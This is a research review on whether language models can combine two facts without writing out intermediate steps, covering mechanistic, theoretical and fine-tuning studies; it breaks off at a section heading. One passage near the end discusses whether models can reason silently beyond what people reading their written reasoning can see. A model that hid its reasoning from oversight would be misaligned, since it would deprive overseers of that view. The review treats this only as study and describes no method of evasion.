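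The same models did much worse when the prompt described a network as a list of connected pairs. Asked to name a point exactly two steps from a given one, they succeeded only 9% to 40% of the time. This question is harder in one respect, because the model also has to exclude points directly connected to the starting point. But the result suggests that even a model with a perfect score on one kind of two-hop question may not do as well on another.

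## How a transformer first learns to guess and later to follow the link

The birth-year scores suggest that most of Allen-Zhu's models pick among the stated years, but the scores don't show how a model guesses or what must change inside it before it follows the link. Guo and colleagues worked out both for a transformer small enough to analyze in detail. They trained it only on two-hop problems. It guessed for several hundred training steps, then suddenly began to answer almost every problem correctly.

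### The training problems

The problems contain no English. Each entity is a symbol from a vocabulary of 30, and each fact is a pair of neighboring symbols, so "A B" means that A leads to B. Two pairs that share a symbol form a chain. A prompt with two chains could look like this:

```
A B   X Y   B C   Y Z   A
```

The last symbol is the question. A leads to B and B leads to C, so the answer is C, which Guo and colleagues call the end entity. In the earlier example, A is Ann, B is Bob, and C is 1987. The real prompts in their study contained five chains in random order, often interleaved, but the pair "A B" always came before "B C".

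The symbols changed roles at random from prompt to prompt, so a bridge entity in one prompt could be an end entity in the next. The model therefore had no facts to memorize and couldn't recognize the possible answers by their type.

The transformer had three layers, each with a single attention head, meaning one set of attention weights. It also had the usual feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. Skipping them hardly changed accuracy at any stage of training, so the model's accuracy depended almost entirely on attention.

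Each training step used 512 new prompts. The model improved slowly until about step 400 (about 205,000 prompts), by which point it gave the correct end entity about the same probability as each of the other four. Its accuracy jumped to nearly 100% after about step 800 (about 410,000 prompts).

The training loss helps explain why guessing came first. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. Spreading probability evenly over all 30 symbols gives a loss of ln 30 ≈ 3.40. Spreading it evenly over only the five end entities gives ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Learning to guess therefore removes just over half of the loss without requiring the model to combine any facts.

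The same holds for birth years. A model that guesses uniformly within a sixty-year range has a loss of ln 60 ≈ 4.09 on the year. Guessing among the three stated years lowers the loss to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and only the remaining 1.10 depends on following the link.

### How the model guesses

To guess among the end entities, the model must distinguish them from the bridge entities. Guo and colleagues call the first symbol of a pair the parent and the second the child. In the example, A and X appear only as parents, C and Z appear only as children, and the bridge entities B and Y each appear once as a parent and once as a child. The model can therefore isolate the end entities by raising a symbol's score when it appears as a child and lowering it when it appears as a parent.

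Layers 2 and 3 do this together. In layer 2, the attention of each child spreads evenly over all the parents before it and copies a blend of them into the child's representation. In layer 3, the attention of the question symbol spreads evenly over all the children. Each child then raises the score of its own symbol and lowers the scores of the parents it has collected. If every such change were worth one point, the example would work out as follows:

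| Child | Raises | Lowers |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | A |
| Y | Y | A, X |
| C | C | A, X, B |
| Z | Z | A, X, B, Y |

The two end entities, C and Z, tie for the highest score at +1, followed by Y at 0, B at −1, X at −3, and A at −4. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the question was A or X, so the model has no basis for choosing between C and Z.

The researchers checked this with the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state into scores for the next token. At step 400, an end entity's contribution in layer 3 raised its own score by 7.14 and lowered the scores of bridge entities earlier in the prompt by 1.55. It barely affected bridge entities that came later (−0.02). The model was therefore responding to the order of this particular prompt, not just avoiding certain symbols it had learned to avoid. The figures are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for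 an exact cancellation, because they don't establish that a bridge entity's score falls all the way to zero.

By step 2,000, when the model was already following links, the two effects had grown to 11.50 and 4.80. So the model kept its method of ruling out bridge entities after it stopped guessing.

The role of layer 1 during the guessing stage is less clear. According to the paper's main text, this layer already copies each parent into its child. But in the appendix, the attention map for step 400 shows layer 1 attending evenly to all earlier tokens. The guessing method doesn't need the copying, because parents and children alternate in the prompt and the model can tell them apart by position alone.

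Allen-Zhu's models may well guess in a simpler way, because they can recognize a year by its form and so don't need to cancel out the names.

### How the model follows the link

After the jump in accuracy, the model uses what Guo and colleagues call a sequential query. On the example prompt, it works like this:

1. In layer 1, attention copies each parent into its child. The representation of B now also contains A, and the representation of C also contains B. In the same way, Y now contains X, and Z contains Y.
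2. In layer 2, the attention of the question symbol, A, goes to the child that contains A. This is B, the bridge entity, and attention copies it into the representation of the question.
3. In layer 3, the attention of the question symbol goes to the child that contains B. This is C, which becomes the answer.

The other chain has no influence, because neither Y nor Z contains A or B. More chains would have no influence either, as long as none shared a symbol with this one. The attention maps from step 10,000 fit this description closely. The initial copying takes one layer and each hop takes another, so a question with k hops needs k + 1 layers.

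### Why the change is sudden

Guo and colleagues hypothesized that the model's slow early improvement came from learning to guess and that the later jump came from the sequential query. To test this, they wrote a much smaller model that could perform the sequential query but could not guess. It has three adjustable numbers, one for each layer's task. α controls the copying of parents, β the search for the bridge entity, and γ the search for the end entity.

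The model uses a simplified formula for attention,

S(u, M) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M),

which is the share of attention that goes to an item with score u when M other items have a score of zero. The shares of attention that go to the right place in the three layers are

w₁ = S(α, N),

w₂ = S(βw₁, 2N),

w₃ = S(γw₁w₂, 2N),

where N stands for the length of the prompt. The loss is −ln S(30w₃, V), where V is the size of the vocabulary.

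The products explain the sudden change. β is multiplied by w₁ because searching for the child that contains A is useless until layer 1 has copied A into it. γ is multiplied by both w₁ and w₂ because the last search depends on the copied parents and the bridge entity. If all three numbers start at zero and N is 23, the length of Guo and colleagues' sequences, then w₁ = 1/24 and w₂ = 1/47. Their product is about 0.0009, so raising γ by 1 would raise the score in the last search by less than a thousandth. Improving one step therefore has almost no benefit while the others are weak, but each improvement makes improving the other steps more useful, and all three then grow quickly together.

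In the simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then fell abruptly as α, β, and γ rose together. The slow early improvement was absent, as expected if guessing had caused it. Since the loss still fell suddenly in a model that had never guessed, a model does not have to guess before it can learn to follow links.

The simulation is weaker evidence about the full transformer. Guo and colleagues removed guessing by writing a different model, with the sequential query built in from the start, rather than by preventing guessing in the original. Their result shows that three steps that depend on each other are enough to produce a sudden jump, but not whether learning to guess speeds up or delays that jump in a real transformer. Researchers could test this by blocking the even attention in layers 2 and 3 early in training and checking when the jump comes.

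### How many layers two hops need

A three-layer transformer can learn two-hop reasoning, and theory predicts as much. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task in which a model repeatedly looks up a symbol's previous occurrence and reads the symbol after it. If a sequence contains "b c", then "a b", and finally "a", the two-hop answer is c. They proved that a transformer with one attention head per layer can follow k hops with

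⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. That is three layers for two hops, and only six for sixteen.

A transformer can manage with so few layers because it can join several links at once. Guo and colleagues describe how this would work in their two-hop problems. Layer 1 copies parents into children, as before. In layer 2, C attends to the earlier B and copies A from it, so C contains the start of its own chain. In layer 3, the question symbol A can attend directly to C. Each added layer roughly doubles the number of hops a model can bridge this way.

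For two hops, this method and the sequential query both take three layers, and Guo and colleagues' transformer learned the sequential query. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with between 500,000 and 5 million parameters on a mixture of problems with up to sixteen hops, and these models seem to have learned something closer to the parallel method. Four layers were enough for four hops, five for eight, and six for sixteen. The transformers may have learned different methods because of their training problems, since a six-layer model that used one layer for each hop could follow only five hops.

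Allen-Zhu's smallest models have 24 layers, far more than either method needs for two hops. The theory doesn't rule out two-hop reasoning in the linear models either. Sanford and colleagues proved that recurrent models such as Mamba need at least k layers for k hops unless their memory is very large, so the minimum for two hops is two layers.

These results concern what a model of a given shape can compute, but they don't guarantee that training on web text will find the right parameters. Sanford and colleagues leave open the theory of how models learn such solutions. The near-chance scores must therefore come from what training finds. Allen-Zhu reaches the same view by comparing architectures, arguing that whether a model can learn a solution matters far more than whether one exists.

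### Does the order of the facts matter?

Guo and colleagues always put the link before the fact that completes it, whereas the birth-year test puts the fact first. Sanford and colleagues' small transformers learned a task with the same order as the birth-year test.

In principle, neither mechanism in Guo and colleagues' transformer depends on the order of the pairs. The sequential query starts from the question, which comes last, so it can attend to every pair. Guessing also works if the example prompt becomes "B C, Y Z, A B, X Y" followed by the question A, because the same one-point scoring gives +1 to C and Z and a negative score to everything else.

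Document order could still affect the accuracy of trained models. In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) tested eight instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on MuSiQue, a set of two- to four-hop questions about real facts. They arranged the documents either in the order of the reasoning, with the link first, or in reverse. When the models answered directly, without fine-tuning, neither order had a consistent advantage. After fine-tuning on MuSiQue, all eight did best with the link first, which raised accuracy by 1.0 to 3.7 percentage points over the original mixed order. The reverse order lowered it by 1.4 to 4.3 points.

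Allen-Zhu put the birth years first to make the test easier, but these results suggest that this may have made it slightly harder, at least for models trained on such questions. The comparison is loose because MuSiQue's documents are much longer than a birth-year statement. The models also still answered a fair number of questions after the researchers removed the document for the first hop, so some of the questions don't test two-hop reasoning. Even so, an effect of a few points could not lower the score of a model that reliably follows links to near 33.3%.

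### From the small transformer to Llama 2

Llama 2 7B behaves like the small transformer in its guessing stage. With two to five chains in the prompt, it gives the right end entity about as much probability as the average wrong one. Guo and colleagues inferred that the model's training had stopped just before the sudden change from guessing to following the link. If so, a little training on two-hop problems should produce that change. They also predicted that training with a single distractor would carry over to several, since the sequential query works with any number of chains.

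The fine-tuning result supports this. After training on 1,000 one-distractor prompts, each seen only about four times, Llama 2 could handle five chains. A model that had learned some trick for telling two chains apart, such as preferring a certain position, would probably have failed with five.

The result is good evidence that the fine-tuned model follows the link, but it doesn't show how. Guo and colleagues didn't trace the attention inside Llama 2, and the parallel method would handle extra chains just as well.

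They also suggest that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are close to the jump, because these two, unlike OLMo 7B, did better with several distractors than with one. This is plausible, and Allen-Zhu's 8B Transformers, which scored about 50% without filler, might be in a similar state. But the small transformer made its jump while training on a single kind of problem in a single format. A model trained on web text could learn the skill for one wording long before another. Its average score would then rise gradually, and a score between chance and 100% would be weak evidence of how close the model was to learning the skill for any particular wording.

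### Can a model learn the skill after pretraining?

Guo and colleagues' quick repair conflicts with Allen-Zhu's advice on training. He recommends adding simple two-hop examples to the pretraining data well before the trillionth token, so that a model's internal representations develop for reasoning while it is still acquiring knowledge. He calls adding the skill later "costly, though not impossible."

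Allen-Zhu's main evidence comes from an experiment he and three colleagues published in 2024. They pretrained small models on artificial math problems with error-free solutions, then tried to teach them to correct their own mistakes using solutions that contained wrong steps, each followed by a marker for going back and then the right step. Models that saw such solutions throughout pretraining improved a great deal, from 78% to 94% on one set of hard problems. Models that first saw them during LoRA fine-tuning did not improve significantly, and with the smallest LoRAs they got worse. Fine-tuning all the parameters worked, but it took as many tokens as the original pretraining.

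In the same experiment, by contrast, a tiny adjustment to one part of the network was enough for the models to learn to detect their mistakes. They did so with about 99% accuracy, although pretraining had included only correct solutions. Allen-Zhu and his colleagues conclude that the models almost had the ability to detect errors already, while correcting them required the models to revise their internal computations.

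Some skills take little training to add after pretraining, while others take much more. So far, two-hop reasoning looks more like error detection, which takes little, since Llama 2 needed only 4,000 presentations of short prompts and Qwen3-8B needed only a small LoRA.

Allen-Zhu also cites a study with Yuanzhi Li, in which models that had stored facts perfectly could not compare or classify them without writing them down first. In one case, a model compared facts barely better than chance after 2.5 million training examples. But these facts were stored in the model's weights, and Allen-Zhu and Li note that models can do a good deal of reasoning about facts in the prompt without writing out the steps. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the birth-year test.

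### A narrow format or a general skill

The evidence that light fine-tuning fixes this failure is also limited. Guo and colleagues used six sentence templates and about twenty names for each kind of entity. They tested the fine-tuned model with more chains but report no test with new kinds of sentences. Llama 2 may have learned to follow links in general, or only in sentences much like its training examples. The LoRA results, which used a separate LoRA for each format, have the same limitation.

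In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that this distinction can matter a lot. They trained two small Qwen3 models on artificial arithmetic problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce given solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and training makes those with a correct final answer more likely. The researchers then tested the models on new arithmetic problems and on HotpotQA, a set of two-hop questions based on Wikipedia. Each HotpotQA answer gets an F1 score between 0 and 1, which measures how well its words match those of the correct answer.

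| Model and training | Arithmetic accuracy | HotpotQA F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, no further training | 2.4% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, supervised | 77.4% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no further training | 13.5% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, supervised | 77.4% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning | 85.3% | 0.67 |

Supervised fine-tuning made both models far better at the arithmetic but had little effect on HotpotQA. The small model's F1 score rose from 0.36 to 0.40, but each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the gain could be chance. The gains from reinforcement learning are too large to be chance. A model can therefore do very well on the format it practiced without learning a skill that carries over, and Guo and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning.

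Reinforcement learning looks better suited to teaching a general skill late in training. In their main experiments, Kabra and colleagues used artificial worlds of 25 invented people, with questions such as who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching. The prompt contained an article about each person. After training on 10,000 questions, Qwen3-0.6B improved its F1 scores on five benchmarks of realistic multi-hop questions by 56% to 131%. The model learned no useful facts from the training, since the people didn't exist. Rewarding the format alone hardly changed its scores, so better formatting alone doesn't explain the improvement.

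However, these models wrote out their reasoning, so each step was only a one-hop question. The training could have made them better at breaking a question into steps without changing their latent reasoning. They had also already been through extensive post-training, which for Qwen3 included a large amount of synthetic reasoning data. Kabra and colleagues therefore show that reinforcement learning can extend a skill to new material, but not that it can create one in a base model that scores at chance.

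*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) notes an ongoing dispute over whether reinforcement learning ever creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a partial answer from an experiment in which they controlled all the training data. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems in two settings with the same underlying logic, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. One setting included problems of up to twenty operations, while the other was rare and included only the simplest problems, with two operations. They then trained all the models with the same reinforcement learning on both settings.

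When the rare setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to it. When it made up 1%, the models could solve problems in that setting with as many as twenty operations after reinforcement learning. This supports Allen-Zhu's advice to include simple examples in pretraining, and suggests that a small share of the data might be enough.

These models wrote out their steps too, and Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. A latent two-hop test has no steps to check. In the birth-year test, a model that guesses would be right on a third of the questions and earn the same reward for them as if it had followed the link. Reinforcement learning would then have to separate the few answers reached by following the link from many lucky guesses, which would be hardest for the models that guess most often.

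### What early training might add

Early examples could have a benefit that none of these tests would detect. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text, then trained them on texts about music, and finally fine-tuned them on chemistry. Some models had already seen part of the music data during pretraining. Right after the music training, this made almost no difference to how well they predicted music texts. After the chemistry training, the models with early exposure had forgotten less about music.

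In another comparison, every model saw the same total amount of music data. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the best results right after that stage, but moving some of it into pretraining gave better results after the chemistry stage. Feng and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they reasoned, so the finding may not apply to two-hop questions. If it does, a late repair could match early training when first tested and still wear off sooner. Guo and colleagues didn't train Llama 2 further between the repair and the test, so their result can't rule this out.

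The two sides have therefore mostly measured different things. Guo and colleagues show that a pretrained model can learn to follow links in a familiar format with little training. Allen-Zhu is concerned with a general skill that later training can build on, and nobody has shown that a model can learn this with as little training. But his evidence for teaching it early comes from other skills. His large training runs did not compare models that saw two-hop examples early with models that saw them late.

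Researchers could test the effect of timing directly by giving copies of one model the same number of two-hop examples early in pretraining, late in pretraining, or only afterward. They would test each copy on questions with new wordings and relations, ask for an immediate answer, and repeat the test after some unrelated fine-tuning. The early version would be expensive, but part of the late version would not, because anyone could fine-tune Allen-Zhu's public 1.3B Transformer on Guo and colleagues' 1,000 prompts, which never mention birth years, and then give it the birth-year test.

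## Invented facts taught by fine-tuning: perfect recall and chance-level combination

The birth-year test puts both facts in the prompt. When a model has to recall the facts from its own weights, a correct answer is harder to interpret. A model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" might recall John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. Or its training data might mention the song and Ono together so often that it can answer without recalling Lennon. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, avoided this problem by inventing facts and teaching them to existing models through fine-tuning. They later revised the paper, renamed it *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, and softened its conclusion.

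No text on the web connects an invented man called Russ with an invented city called Showing, so a model can't have memorized the answer in pretraining and can't guess it from a familiar association. If the two facts also appear in separate training documents, a score above chance must come from combining them.

### The training data

Balesni and colleagues generated 693 triplets of a person, that person's spouse, and the spouse's birth city. Every triplet gives two one-hop questions (who is Russ married to, and where was Hay born?) and one two-hop question (where was Russ's spouse born?). Each name and city is a single token for Llama 3.

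For 450 of the triplets, the training data included the two-hop question as well as the one-hop questions, answered once directly and once with written steps. These examples were meant to give the model a reason to learn a general method of joining facts. For the other 243 triplets, the model saw only the one-hop questions, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. Each question and answer appeared in 30 different wordings, which made

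30 × (450 × 4 + 243 × 2) = 68,580

training examples.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o. All four were already instruction-tuned, unlike the base models in the birth-year test. The test prompts included 20 solved examples, so a lack of examples can't explain a failure.

### Recall without combination

The models learned the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored at chance, and Llama 3 8B scored zero.

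If the 243 test triplets had 243 different cities, guessing from the list of cities would be right 0.4% of the time. Accuracy would then reveal little about a slight ability to combine facts, so Balesni and colleagues also compared the loss of the two open models, Llama and Qwen, on the correct answers with their loss on answers shuffled among the questions. A model with even a slight preference for the right city would have a lower loss on the correct answers. The two losses stayed nearly identical throughout training.

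The one-hop control reused questions from training, so a model could pass it by memorizing those sentences. The chain-of-thought results make it unlikely that the model had only memorized them. To answer a new two-hop question by writing out its reasoning, the model had to produce both facts in a setting where it had never seen them, and it usually could.

The 450 worked triplets didn't help with direct answers. In a further experiment on Llama 3 8B, Balesni and colleagues removed the written-out solutions from the training data, then all the two-hop examples. Chain-of-thought performance became much worse, but direct answers were at chance in every version. The model could evidently store the 450 composed answers without learning a method that worked on the other 243 triplets. The researchers acknowledge that each bridge entity appeared in only two single facts and one composed fact, which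 may have been too few to make the model learn a general method.

### Learning the two facts together

Llama 3 8B did better when the two facts about a triplet always appeared in the same training document, with the marriage stated before the birthplace. It then answered some of the new two-hop questions directly, and its loss was better than chance.

This is weaker evidence of two-hop reasoning than it may seem. When "Showing" regularly follows "Russ" in the same document, ordinary next-token training can connect the two directly, without going through Hay. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves.

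They also put other text between the two facts. Sentences about the couple's height and hobbies made little difference. Facts about three other triplets lowered accuracy, and facts about ten reduced it to chance. Even then, the loss remained better than chance, so the model had still learned something about which city belonged to which person.

In another version, the researchers did no fine-tuning and put the facts in the prompt, along with those of ten other triplets in random order. Llama 3 8B again scored above zero. The baseline is higher here, because picking one of the eleven cities in the prompt at random would be right 9% of the time. The model also doesn't have to retrieve either fact from its weights.

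### One invented fact and one known fact

The test that changed the paper's conclusion most combined an invented fact with a real one. In fine-tuning, the model learns that an invented person has some connection to a real thing, for example that Zara Hughes-Marsjanska works at a certain bridge. The two-hop question is which city that bridge is in, a fact the model learned in pretraining. No document contains both facts.

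Fine-tuned models can answer some of these questions directly. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) reran the test, which has 18 sets of 20 invented facts and 1,380 two-hop questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B answered 17% correctly, in line with the original result. It answered 67% correctly when the question named the real bridge, so that it needed only the second fact. The model therefore joined the facts on roughly a quarter of the questions where it knew the second one.

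Answers such as cities or years are sometimes easy to guess, so some of the 17% comes from guessing. Balesni and colleagues checked for this by comparing the loss on the correct answers with the loss on shuffled answers, as before. The advantage over chance varied widely by entity type. Because the person is invented, the model can't have learned a shortcut from the question to the answer, so any real advantage must come from combining two separately learned facts.

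Balesni and colleagues always put the invented fact first and the known fact second, so their tests don't show whether a model could start from a known fact and continue with an invented one.

### Are the facts in the wrong layers?

One possible reason for the failure with two invented facts is that information only moves from earlier layers to later ones. If a model stores the marriage in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10, it finds Hay too late to look up where Hay was born.

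Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed this layer-order hypothesis in *Hopping Too Late*, which studied how pretrained models answer questions about real facts. To find the layer at which an entity first became readable, they inserted a token's internal representation into a separate prompt that asks for a description of an entity, and recorded what the model wrote.

In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity and the final answer both became readable at later layers when the model knew both facts but failed to combine them. When it answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average, at the end of its description ("the performer of Imagine"), and the final answer became readable at layer 13.5, at the end of the prompt. In the failures, the averages were 11.9 and 17.2.

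Biran and colleagues then tested whether an earlier start would help. They copied a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one and resumed the computation from there, so that the representation passed through the earlier layers again. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures across six models. These figures are upper limits on what the method could achieve in practice, because they counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 31/2 = 496 such pairs, and nobody knows in advance which one to use.

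In two-hop questions, the bridge entity seems to become readable before the final answer, but this order does not hold for longer questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found no reversal with two hops. With four hops, however, the final answer became readable in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Models therefore do not always reach their answers by working through the hops in order.

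Balesni and colleagues argue that layer order doesn't fully explain their result. If a model spread its facts evenly over the layers, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%, far above what they found. But this assumes an even spread. If fine-tuning puts all the new facts into the same few layers, the model could nearly always retrieve the first fact too late to look up the second.

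To test the hypothesis more directly, they trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. Then they trained all the layers on the two-hop examples and repeated the cycle once. The loss on new two-hop questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

This counts against the hypothesis but doesn't rule it out. Training in stages made the model worse at recalling single facts and at answering with written steps, so it had fewer facts to combine. The last stage also changed every layer, which might have undone some of the arrangement.

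### Rewarding recall of the bridge entity

The second attempted repair was to reward the model for finding the bridge entity. During training on two-hop questions, Balesni and colleagues added a penalty at layer 10, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. The total loss was

L = L_LM + cL_aux,

where L_LM is the usual next-token loss, L_aux is the penalty, and c sets its weight. In one version, the penalty was low if the representation would lead the model to output the bridge entity's name. In the other, it was low if the representation resembled the one the model uses for that name as an input.

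Neither version raised accuracy on new questions. The penalty reached zero on the training questions, so the model had learned to represent those bridge entities as intended. On the test questions, the first penalty stayed near 10. Spreading probability evenly over Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would give a penalty of ln 128,000 ≈ 11.8, so the model had barely learned to find bridge entities it hadn't been trained on.

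The model never found the bridge entity on the test questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether finding it would have been enough to answer them. As Balesni and colleagues point out, the penalty also didn't encourage the model to use the bridge entity for a second lookup.

They suspect the problem is a mismatch between the model's internal forms of a name as an output and as an input. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but to use "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. If these facts appear in separate training documents, nothing requires the two forms to match. Writing the name down solves the problem because the output then becomes an input.

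An experiment by Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, supports this explanation in a small transformer trained on artificial facts. They took the model's internal state from answering the first one-hop question and inserted it where the second question would name the bridge entity. When the model had seen the facts only in one-hop questions, it could not continue to the answer at all.

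Shi found a similar mismatch in large pretrained models, and a way to reduce it. Shi's method adds the penalty

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖².

Here h is the model's representation at the end of a phrase such as "the bridge where Zara Hughes-Marsjanska works", and e is the original model's representation of the real bridge when it reads the bridge's name in a neutral sentence. The penalty applies at the layer where the second lookup stops drawing on the bridge entity, which is layer 18 in Llama 3 8B. Another term keeps the representations for other people from changing.

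On the half-invented test, this worked much better than the two earlier penalties, which Shi applied at the same position and layer:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| Penalty based on the input form of the name | 17% | 11% |
| Penalty based on the output form of the name | 22% | 20% |
| Shi's penalty | 49% | 41% |
| Real entity named in the question | 67% | 66% |

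The training contained no two-hop questions, so the gain can't come from practice at joining facts. The comparison suggests that models can often do the second lookup if the first fact is in a usable form. But Shi tested only bridge entities that the models already knew from pretraining. An invented person like Hay has no well-established representation for the method to target, so it may not help when both facts are new.

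### Does a model have to store each fact twice?

A conventional program could answer two-hop questions with a single table of facts, looking up Russ's spouse and then the spouse's birthplace. A transformer can't reuse the table this way within a single pass, so it may need a second copy in later layers. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) tested this by measuring how much information models had to store.

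Johnston and colleagues invented populations of 1,000 to 250,000 people. Each person had 17 randomly assigned relations to others, such as a mother or a boss, and four properties, such as a birth city. Two-hop questions took the form "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" The team trained transformers with between 250,000 and 15 million parameters from scratch on this data, with ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question.

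It takes log₂ N bits to specify one person among N. Leaving aside names and properties, a population with R relations per person therefore requires:

- NR log₂ N bits to store every fact once;
- 2NR log₂ N bits to store every fact twice;
- NR² log₂ N bits to memorize the answer to every two-hop question separately.

With 10,000 people and 17 relations, these come to about 2.3 million, 4.5 million, and 38 million bits. An earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that a fully trained transformer can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the three methods would need about 1.1 million, 2.3 million, and 19 million parameters.

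Johnston and colleagues used each model's loss to estimate how many bits it had learned under each of the three assumptions, and checked which estimate came closest to 2 bits per parameter. For models that answered directly, the assumption that every fact is stored twice fit best. For models that wrote out the steps, the results were closer to storing every fact once, as expected if the model can reuse the same table for the next step.

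The fit is approximate. The smallest models on each population stored much less than 2 bits per parameter, and the curves flattened again as the models approached a perfect score. On one-hop questions alone, the main runs reached 1.6 bits per parameter. This 20% shortfall makes the measure less precise, but the hypotheses' predictions differ by at least a factor of two.

A different kind of test gave the same result. Johnston and colleagues removed certain two-hop questions from the training data but kept every fact as a one-hop question. If a model stores two copies of each fact, it should be able to answer a new two-hop question only if it has practiced the first fact as a first step and the second fact as a second step in other two-hop questions. The results matched this prediction, and learning either fact from one-hop questions alone was not enough.

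The same rule would explain why Balesni and colleagues' models failed. The 243 test triplets appeared only in one-hop questions, so training never required the models to make a second copy. The rule is harder to reconcile with the half-invented test. Pretraining may well have trained the model to use the real fact as a second step, but the invented fact appeared only by itself, and Johnston and colleagues' models failed in that situation. Pretraining seems to make a new first fact easier to use, possibly because the model already represents real entities in a consistent way.

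The layer experiment also suggests that having a copy of a fact in the right layers may not be enough. Balesni and colleagues placed the birthplaces in later layers, where the second lookup should happen, and the model still couldn't use them. Zhang and colleagues found that when a small transformer sees a fact only in one-hop questions, its lower layers do the lookup, so its upper layers mainly learn to turn the finished answer into output.

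Johnston and colleagues also used linear probes to look for the bridge entity inside their models, but could not confirm their hypothesis this way. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal state. If a model first finds Bob's mother and then her boss, a probe should be able to identify the mother partway through.

The probes recovered the bridge entity poorly. In the largest model examined, with 13.6 million parameters, the best probe had a loss of 3.67, compared with 6.47 for a predictor with no information. But probes for Bob's other relations, which the question didn't ask about, did nearly as well, with a loss of 3.76. The bridge entity was no easier to recover in models that seemed to join facts than in a model that had apparently memorized every answer separately.

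A linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, so this doesn't refute the hypothesis. But nobody has found the two copies themselves, so the evidence for them is how much the models stored and which new questions they could answer. These models were also at least 500 times smaller than Llama 3 8B and learned from a single question template.

### Why the conclusion changed

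In the first version of their paper, Balesni and colleagues concluded that language models lack a general ability to join facts without writing out the steps. They called this the two-hop curse and suggested it might be a fundamental limit. They also saw a possible safety benefit, because a model that can't do much reasoning silently has to write down any complicated plan, and people can read it.

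The revised paper weakened its claim mainly because the half-invented test showed models joining two facts that they had learned separately. The remaining claim is that models fail to join two facts when both are new and were learned from separate documents. The paper also warns that success with real facts may come from shortcuts, and that failure with invented facts may come from the artificial way they were taught. Thirty template wordings of a fact are a poor substitute for the many contexts in which a real person or place appears during pretraining.

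This also makes the original result less reassuring. A model that can't silently combine two newly taught facts might still combine facts it learned in pretraining, the source of most of its knowledge.

GPT-4o also fails to combine two invented facts, so small size doesn't explain the failure. The evidence for GPT-4o is weaker than for Llama and Qwen, because Balesni and colleagues could measure only its accuracy, not its loss, and may have missed a slight ability to combine the facts. GPT-4o also did worse than GPT-4o-mini when writing out its steps, which may mean that OpenAI's fine-tuning service taught it the facts less well.

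Shi's results for a larger open model support the same conclusion. They come from a different test, in which fine-tuning changes a fact about a real person, such as their nationality, and the model must answer a question about something that follows from it, such as their country's head of state. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 answered 30% of these questions correctly, and the 14-billion-parameter version answered 38%. On the same chains with the original facts, they scored 54% and 61%. The larger model did better in both cases, but its score was still 23 points lower with newly taught facts than with the original ones, compared with 24 points lower for the smaller model.

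## Models trained from scratch with and without composed examples

Nobody knows exactly which facts appeared together in a pretrained model's training data, so fine-tuning experiments can't fully show what data a model needs before it can combine two stored facts. Researchers who train a model from scratch control all of its training data.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim and colleagues trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, plus one friend and one enemy. Half of the people, the exposed group, also appear in composed text, which gives the result of joining two facts, for example that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford. The other half, the withheld group, appear only in ordinary biographies. Friends and enemies always belong to the same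 half, so a withheld person never appears in composed text, even as someone's friend.

After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people, then tested it on questions about the remaining quarter and the withheld group. The model had to answer immediately, and only exact matches counted as correct.

### Nine kinds of extra text

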